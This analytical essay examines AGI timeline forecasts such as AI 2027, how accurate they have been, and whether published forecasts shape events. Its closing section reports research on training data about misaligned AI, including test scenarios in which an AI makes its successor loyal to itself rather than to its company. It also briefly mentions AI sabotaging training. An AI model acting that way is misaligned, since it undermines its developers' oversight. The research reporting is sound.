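But writing guesses as equations makes their errors easier to find. Nobody could have found the mistake about diminishing returns if Kokotajlo had only described his intuitions in a paragraph. One commenter, who had spent over a decade in technology forecasting, placed *AI 2027* in the top 1% of such reports. He thought people who just believe these reports' conclusions tend to regret it, and that the reports' value is in showing which assumptions matter.

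Others thought a bad model could be worse than none. One cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper that European politicians used to justify austerity before other economists found an error in its spreadsheet. In both cases the harm came from people trusting a precise number. titotal advised making plans that work under extreme uncertainty. That is sensible, but people with limited time and money still need at least a rough probability of an early date to decide how much to spend on preparing for it.

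### What the later model does differently

In December 2025 the team replaced both methods with a single model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model's first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff, which is an easier target than a superhuman coder. The model then follows AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until AI can do all AI research and perhaps improve itself into a superintelligence.

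To compare the two models, the team used Lifland's best guesses and the old target. The old model gave January 2027 with the faster curve, and the new one gives December 2031. The team traces the five years to four changes:

- about two years from expecting less help from AI before it can do all the coding, partly because of diminishing returns and the bug;
- about one year from slower growth in computing power and staff;
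- about one year from counting the computing power that experiments need;
- about one year from new estimates of other numbers, mostly to do with time horizons.

The team says that correcting the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. This reflects poorly on the original forecast, but it also suggests that the model helped shape the team's views. Kokotajlo wrote that he still intuitively expected coding to be fully automated within five years, and that he had moved to later dates mostly because the model gave later dates. If the team had wanted the model only to support a conclusion, it would have had little reason to publish one that undermined that conclusion.

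The new model addresses the plain errors and part of the complaint about the past. It simulates AI progress from the 2010s onward and uses that history to set one of its main numbers, the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. It also lets the reduction per doubling vary. Lifland told Filan that he chose his estimate by asking himself how much harder some tasks are than others, before looking at what his answers implied for the date.

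The new model doesn't deal with titotal's main objection. Lifland now gives the faster curve a 90% chance, twice as much as before, for much the same reasons. The horizon still becomes infinite, but after a fixed amount of progress in computing power and algorithms instead of a fixed number of months. If that progress slows, the date moves later. The new model is also more complicated than the old one, which titotal considers a fault when there is so little data. The team says many of the model's numbers are still intuitive guesses. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland said the problem was unavoidable until people agreed on which trend to extend and what its levels meant.

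The choice of curve may matter less than it did. With Kokotajlo's other estimates, the faster curve gives an automated coder in 2029 and regular doubling gives 2034. But if the horizon keeps doubling about every four months, as it had recently, regular doubling gives 2030. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this pace would last. He suspected it came from a rapid increase in one kind of training, which companies couldn't keep expanding so quickly.

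## Whether near-term forecasts have run too early

If AGI forecasts were mainly promotion, they should tend to predict progress too early, and forecasts by people who profit from AI should be the furthest off. Enough of the predicted dates have now passed to check this. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Company leaders and *AI 2027* have been slightly early.

Older predictions of human-level AI did much worse. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 of them, going back to 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, so its predicted arrival stayed about a generation away for decades. Such a date is near enough to attract funding but too far off to be checked before the funding ends. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, but AI Impacts later traced this finding to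 a spreadsheet error, and the two agreed.

### Forecasts that have come due

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting) underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders mostly expected faster progress than occurred. Todd says that when they promised something within six months, anyone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

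He calls that a small error, but the same error could be large over a longer period. If a forecast of AGI in three years were off by the same factor, AGI would take three to nine years. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In 2026 he wrote that models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, which is a weaker claim and covers fewer programmers.

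According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the AI Digest website recruited 421 people for a survey, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. They were enthusiasts, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table combines their median forecasts with two from Todd's article. Revenue is annualised (the latest month's figure multiplied by 12).

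| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025 | Survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults), end of 2025 | Survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | Survey | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem, 2025 | Survey | 2% | About 0.6% |
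| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The enthusiasts' forecasts ran too early in some cases and too late in others. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench and greatly overestimated public concern, but underestimated revenue by almost half. Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most people who answered the same question, but he still greatly underestimated progress. He says he had often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and progress then followed the faster one.

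The largest miss was in maths. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

But accurate forecasts of test scores don't show who is right about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Ege Erdil, one of the founders of Mechanize, disagree less about future scores than about what the scores mean, so Erdil can expect AI to pass every current test soon and still think AGI is decades away.

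Forecasters had also underestimated AI systems' test scores in an earlier tournament on the platform Metaculus. However, an analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that they had overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

### What the expert panel expected

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys 339 experts, including AI scientists, economists and industry leaders, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, to track how their views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem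 by 2040. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about 14 years before that deadline.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Three days before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

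The panel has slowly moved toward expecting larger effects. In one question, panelists rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

LEAP's AGI dates remain much later than those of *AI 2027*. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that can beat 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. The median date, assuming that happens, was 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

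The experts may be making the same mistake about AGI that they made about the time horizon, or they may think that tests leave out most of what makes someone good at a job. The superforecasters made that distinction when LEAP asked when AI would beat their own benchmark score at forecasting. Their median answer was 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes several who thought an early win would mean little, because the test has many questions about weather, sport and finance, where AI has better access to data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial reason to stress that point.

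### How *AI 2027* has done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured how fast events were moving compared with their scenario. If the scenario allowed ten months for a change that took twenty, the pace would be 50%. They put the overall pace in 2025 at about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of grouping them by type first, gave 75%.

At 65%, the scenario's later events slip by a year or two. It has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, or about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by the pace gives

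21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

which is late 2027 to mid-2029.

*AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, which was one of the scenario's worst misses. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

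The authors also graded their own descriptions. Those grades are weaker evidence than the numbers, because descriptions are easier to grade generously and other people can check the numbers. The authors called the passage about AI agents functioning "more like employees" in 2025 fairly accurate, though Gyges had cited the same line as an example of hype.

By August 2026 the team thought events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It had also moved its forecasts earlier. The table gives each author's median date for an automated coder, which could replace a company's whole coding staff.

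| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead attribute the April change mostly to faster growth in METR's time horizons (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This cut, which was a judgement rather than a measurement, also moved his date earlier.

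In August they added a method that doesn't use time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate how much AI speeds up programmers. If the speed-up is u, they assume that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

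5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The current speed-up is hard to pin down. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its method biased this downward, while Anthropic's employees estimated 4 on average. With the other guesses unchanged, a speed-up of 1.2 gives May 2029 and a speed-up of 4 gives September 2027. A large disagreement about the present therefore moves the date by less than two years.

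The biggest revision came in November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think AI will probably surpass a team of the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

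Kokotajlo's forecasts follow a different pattern from the ones Armstrong and Sotala collected. At the start of 2026 he expected an automated coder in almost four years, and by August he expected one in 15 months. In 2025, when the evidence seemed weaker, he had also moved his forecasts to later dates. Someone who only wanted AGI to seem close would have had no reason to do that.

Outsiders can't fully check the evidence for the latest move. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement of a company that profits if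 people believe it is far ahead.

The report also does not fully support the headline of the November post, which says the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all". Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Progress has doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power stopping it, but such a shortage could still slow progress later, when researchers have far more ideas than chips to test them on.

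### Longer tasks and real work

METR's time horizons are the closest thing the two sides have to a shared measure. In March 2025 the longest horizon, at the usual 50% success rate, was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Someone who started from one hour in March 2025 could have made any of these forecasts for 20 months later:

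| Assumption | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| The long-run trend, doubling every 7 months | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months, as in the *AI 2027* team's model | 22 hours |
| The same, but with each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 48 hours |

The result is far above the long-run trend and fairly close to what steady doubling every 4.5 months would produce. It does not show whether the doubling time is getting shorter. METR had introduced harder tasks by November, so the comparison is rough.

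Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra then raised her forecast to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). With a month of the year left, her first forecast looks better than her second, although she was forecasting results on METR's earlier kind of task.

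The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than those taking two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth around 2024 may have come from models moving through the range where difficulty barely rises.

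A long time horizon on METR's chart also doesn't mean that AI can do ordinary work tasks of the same length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks, which would be about 12 minutes. He also found that the horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

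This is the best recent evidence against the early forecasts, but the 80% standard makes the gap look especially large. Suppose 15% of real tasks are impossible because someone forgot to supply a file or password. An AI would then have to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall (0.80/0.85 ≈ 0.94), so its measured horizon would be very short even if it were good at long tasks. Naam considers this objection and still thinks the forecasts need revising, though he calls AI's real-world abilities impressive.

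METR found a similar gap on tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show a speed-up mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on millions of attempts. If models don't improve in the same way at choosing good research questions, the later steps of the forecasts will take longer.

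### Marcus on *AI 2027*

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argued in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* (2025) that companies could generate endless practice problems in maths and coding, but not in subjects like war or trade, where nobody knows the right answers. That claim has held up well. He also doubted that AI agents would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. The AI 2027 team now accepts that AI was speeding up research less than it had predicted.

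Marcus was wrong to think that agents would probably spend years as demonstrations that engineers were still debugging. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that by February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. Marcus also said the scenario almost certainly underestimated the time left before AGI "by years if not decades". About 60% of the way from its publication to the end of 2027, events are months behind the scenario. Todd adds that Marcus called it "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress in maths.

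Marcus's arithmetic doesn't help his case much. He supposes that the darker ending needs eight unlikely things to happen, gives each a 5% chance and multiplies them to get about 4 in 100 billion. With 70% for each, the answer would be about 6%, so the result depends almost entirely on the 5%, for which he gives no evidence. He also treats the eight as independent, although one of them, AI becoming good at research, would make several of the others more likely. He is right that the exact story was improbable, but its authors had already said so.

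### Forecasts of growth

Forecasters disagree even more about the economy. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) contrasts economists, who almost all expect AI to leave growth below 3% a year, with technologists, some of whom expect as much as 30%. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in less than three years at 30%.

Debate has done little to narrow the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. In a 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median estimate was initially 5% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts. Participants then read one another's reasoning and could win money for predicting the other group's answers. The superforecasters' median fell to 2.5%, while the AI experts' median stayed at 25%. Members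 of a smaller group later spent 20 to 80 hours each on the question and also failed to converge.

The earlier accuracy of superforecasters and experts offers little guidance about which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts in the same tournament on 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

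Forecasters disagree within professions as well as between them. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group, including AI company employees, expected annual US growth of 2.5%. Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected growth of only about 3.5%. The economists disagreed more about what such AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

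The evidence so far doesn't settle the disagreement between economists and technologists. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that it has had none. Economists can cite this in support of their view, but the technologists mostly predict explosive growth after AI can do nearly all work, which it can't yet do.

Other large claims also haven't reached their deadlines. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. *2025 in AI predictions* notes a cluster of people who expect very large effects by 2030, and it is too early to judge most of those forecasts.

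### What accuracy in a boom can prove

People with a stake in AI have predicted earlier dates than everyone else, as one would expect if their forecasts were promotional. But people without a stake have usually been too late by more than those with one were too early. The superforecasters' dates, for example, were less accurate than the company leaders'.

Accurate forecasts don't prove that the leaders were unbiased. A stockbroker who tells every client to buy shares looks wise in a rising market. AI has improved faster than most of the evidence in early 2025 suggested, so an honest forecaster would probably have predicted slower progress than occurred, and one who moved the dates earlier to please investors might have been about right. Dozens of correct forecasts are only slightly stronger evidence than one, because most of them came true through the same burst of progress.

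Todd also had something at stake. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, and in March 2025 he wrote an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. A finding that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow makes that article look better. But he reports his own misses, and LEAP had recorded his formal forecasts in advance. His verdict on company leaders is harder to check, since they often speak loosely and seldom give probabilities.

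Famous forecasts are also an unusual sample, because journalists favour startling dates, much as investors favour founders who believe in them. They could therefore run early even if forecasters as a group did not. *AI 2027* became known for the single year its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median estimates.

An author whose forecasts are accurate may still be campaigning. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same post that moves their dates forward. A campaigner can argue a case using only accurate forecasts by publishing the alarming ones first.

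The successful forecasts so far are mostly about test scores, chips and revenue, where forecasters could extend existing trends. They cannot use the trend in SWE-bench scores to predict whether an AI will sabotage its successor's training, or whether a committee will vote to switch it off.

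## Whether publishing a forecast changes what happens

A forecast about AI reaches people who build, fund and regulate AI. If they act on what they read, the forecast may help bring about the events it describes, or help prevent them. Soon after *AI 2027* came out, Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, accused it of helping to cause the events it predicted.

### The charge that the story hides people's choices

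Huang posted on social media that trying to predict AI's future "accurately" was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She explained why to her friend Jessica Dai on Reboot's podcast *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. In Huang and Dai's view, the forecasters' credentials and charts make one future look settled, so readers conclude that nothing they do will matter, and people who might have changed the outcome don't try. A friend of Huang's who works in AI safety told her the scenario was depressing.

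*AI 2027* says that its authors hope the story won't come true, but Huang complained that they put this in a footnote. She also found it hard to locate the points where a company or a government could have acted differently. The most obvious one is the committee's 6–4 vote, which she thought left the fate of the universe to two random people. Dai suggested a "choose your own adventure" version that let readers try different decisions. Huang noted that players in the team's war games had something like this, because they acted and immediately saw the results. She also wanted the team to publish its policy recommendations at the same time as the story, but the full set came out 15 months later.

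Some of these complaints are hard to reconcile. Huang also said that *AI 2027* reads like science fiction and would probably not convince ordinary readers, but a story that few people believe can't make many people give up. Dai thought a typical reader might be alarmed enough to write to Congress, which would make the predicted disaster less likely. Their complaint about anchoring is stronger. Huang objected to *AI 2027* drawing one definite line on a chart while saying that the true path could be almost anywhere, because readers remember the line.

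Amodei has made a similar complaint about people who think AI will inevitably end in disaster, calling this "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" in a passage collected in *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*. His criticism doesn't quite apply to *AI 2027*, which has an ending where people survive. It applies better to Barnett and colleagues' claim that nobody can prevent full automation.

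### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo takes part of the charge seriously. He told jasmi.news that he expects AI companies to put *AI 2027* in their investor pitch decks and use the money they raise to go faster. He also expects them to cite the scenario's Chinese rival when they want to cut corners on safety. He said this worry keeps him up at night "a bit".

He answers that the companies would be making excuses for what they already wanted to do, and would find another excuse if *AI 2027* didn't exist. He also argues that the public needs to know where AI is heading. He says he would feel silly telling people that their bus was about to go off a cliff, but that they mustn't mention it in case the driver sped up. He thinks the best hope is that the driver will brake.

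The forecast could make little difference to AI companies and still influence other people. Kokotajlo says that many employees of AI companies already expected something like *AI 2027*, whereas most other people had hardly thought about it.

The bus comparison leaves out the companies' reason for going fast. No driver wants to reach a cliff, but AI companies expect enormous rewards from the same technology that creates the danger, so a forecast that AGI is close might well lead them to speed up.

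According to Reboot, Kokotajlo told Huang that he didn't expect to affect events much, and that a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang thinks Kokotajlo underrates his own influence.

### How a prediction can make itself true

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, using the example of a bank. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money, and the bank will fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) connects this with performativity, the idea that economic models can help create the markets they describe. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a well-known case in which Chicago traders in the 1970s began using a formula to calculate what stock options should cost, and market prices moved closer to the formula's.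 After the 1987 crash, market prices moved away from it again.

Moore's law is a closer parallel to AI forecasting. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a future co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, which he later revised to every two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how this observation became an industry plan. By 1994 the American chipmakers' association was using it as the baseline for its technology roadmap. Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it.

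Moore's forecast was useful because a new generation of chips needs new materials, machines and designs at about the same time, and the forecast gave suppliers a shared date to work to. But it could only speed up what was physically possible, so a forecast of doubling every week would have failed however many people believed it. AGI has no agreed specification that suppliers could divide among themselves. Still, companies that build power stations and chip factories have to guess demand years ahead, and a widely believed date for AGI could affect their guesses.

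Publishing a prediction can also make it less likely to come true. Dai mentioned the theory that Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election partly because forecasters were so confident she would win that some of her supporters stayed at home. Nobody has shown that this happened on a large enough scale to matter. By contrast, Dai thought predictions about who would become pope had no effect, since the people making them didn't get a vote.

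Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. He points to union contracts that restrict AI, hunger strikes outside AI companies and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. He also cites Marx, whose prediction of class conflict both inspired revolutionary movements and helped their opponents organise.

### Why an accurate forecast may not be harmless

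A simple model helps to separate a forecast's accuracy from its influence. Suppose that a famous forecaster says AGI will arrive in f years, and that it actually arrives in T years, where

T = a + b × f

Here b measures how far the true date moves when the published date moves by one year, and a covers everything else. The forecast comes true if T equals f, which means f = a + b × f, or

f* = a / (1 − b)

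This works if b is less than 1. If b were exactly 1, the true date would move as far as the forecast did, so the two would never match unless a were 0, in which case every forecast would come true.

If an early forecast attracts investment and so brings AGI closer, b is positive. If it frightens voters into demanding a slowdown, b is negative. The table shows an example of each and a case where nobody reacts. In all three cases, people would expect AGI in 12 years if the forecaster said nothing.

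| Published forecast | Investors react (a = 4, b = 0.5) | Nobody reacts (a = 8, b = 0) | Voters react (a = 12, b = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6.5 years | 8 years | 9.5 years |
| 8 years | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| None (people expect 12) | 10 years | 8 years | 6 years |

A forecast of eight years is exactly right in all three columns. But compared with not publishing it, the forecast makes AGI arrive two years earlier if investors react and two years later if voters do. Someone who checks the forecast afterwards can see that it was right but not which of these happened, so accuracy alone can't show that a forecast was harmless.

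A forecast can turn out wrong partly because people acted on it. If voters react to a forecast of five years and AGI arrives after nine and a half, the forecaster looks like an alarmist, even if the warning delayed AGI by three and a half years.

b combines the reactions of many people. If investors contribute 0.3 and regulators −0.2, the total is 0.1, and it could turn negative if the public became more worried. The model also covers only the date of AGI, and Kokotajlo might accept a slightly earlier date if his readers were much better prepared for it.

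Researchers have run experiments on how warnings about AI affect public opinion and how stories about AI affect AI models. The evidence about investors and governments is mostly anecdotal.

### Money and talent

The best-known claim that warnings about AI have sped up its development comes from Sam Altman. In February 2023 he tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. But Altman had a reason to exaggerate. Smoking Robot (2023) describes the tweet as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had blamed people like Altman for the doom he predicted for humanity.

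*How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) supports part of this account. Hagey, a journalist, reports that Yudkowsky influenced the investor Peter Thiel's early bets on AI, inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. However, Yudkowsky initially wanted to bring about superintelligence sooner, so some of his influence may have come from promoting AI rather than warning about it.

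People can also exaggerate these stories when they retell them. In the discussion of *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supports work on AI safety, corrected the claim about him. He said he had missed DeepMind's first funding round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

The evidence about OpenAI's founding is better, because some of it dates from the time. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which later became public through a lawsuit, Altman wrote that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Fear of AI and a belief that it was coming anyway both seem to have contributed to the decision to start OpenAI. Concern about safety also helped to create Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly for that reason. Tallinn led Anthropic's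 first big funding round, of $124 million, in 2021.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. Neural networks made a major advance in image recognition in 2012, and Google and Facebook were soon competing to hire researchers doing such work. Investors would probably have discovered AI within a few years anyway. Anthropic might have hired people who would otherwise have done similar work at OpenAI, or it might have intensified the race between companies.

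The warnings in these stories were also mostly general arguments that AI would be powerful and dangerous, without predictions of when. Kokotajlo gives no example of a company using *AI 2027* to raise money. OpenAI announced its $40 billion funding round three days before the scenario came out, so the scenario's publication can't have caused that round.

### Governments

In May 2025 Vice-President Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

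Vance had already dismissed worries about safety in his Paris speech, two months before *AI 2027* came out, and his later answer to Douthat was, if anything, less confident. This weakens the argument a critic could make that he drew the wrong lesson from *AI 2027* and came away more worried about China than about AI. The White House's AI Action Plan that July is consistent with *AI 2027* having had no effect on the administration, having encouraged it to race, or having made a few officials slightly more cautious.

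The 2026 requests for pacing are no easier to trace to a forecast. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about automated AI research, which is central to *AI 2027*. But they could see their own companies' progress, so they didn't need to learn about it from Kokotajlo.

### Public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how people react to warnings of catastrophe. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants:

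- 3,000 Americans in February;
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain in May;
- 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about either AI's threat to humanity's survival, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

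Headlines about human survival made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe that threatens it. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up by a point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

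The experiments mainly tested the claim, also made by Bender and Hanna, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The second experiment gave this some support: people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the result narrowly missed significance after the same correction. The larger third experiment showed no such effect. People in all the groups still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than to threaten human survival.

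This is good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out readers' other worries. Legislators and newspapers might still be distracted, because committee hearing time and front-page space are limited.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang directly tested whether forecast dates affect people's views. ScienceBlog reports that they surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some read that human-level AI could arrive by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group was given no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but didn't meaningfully change when they expected job losses or how much they supported policies such as retraining.

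A forecast that doesn't change readers' expectations can't do much through public opinion to speed AI up or slow it down. But Menon and Zhang could have missed a modest effect. With about 610 people in each group, a difference of five percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance, and five points can decide an election. Their participants also read a single message in a survey, when AI was much less capable. A story that their friends and the vice-president were discussing might have affected them more.

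Opinions are also easier to change than behaviour. In an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) also recorded whether participants signed real petitions on Change.org. They found that people knew little about AI and automation, but pessimism about its effect on jobs was widespread. Many also wanted the government to act. Such people may not need a forecast to worry them, and could be more interested in hearing what they can do about it.

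### AI models as readers

Forecasts also end up in the text that companies use to train AI. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, the AI researcher Alex Turner warned that a model trained on many predictions of AI turning against people might learn to behave that way.

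In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a small model from scratch. They left the training text of one version unchanged and removed most discussion of AI from another's. They added invented documents to the other two, making up about 1% of the text, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of imaginary situations with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting. Some of the situations came from *AI 2027*, including one based on Agent-4's plan to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company.

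The table shows how often each version chose the harmful action. The researchers invented documents covering situations like those in the first set of questions, but none for the second set.

| Training text | Situations covered | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

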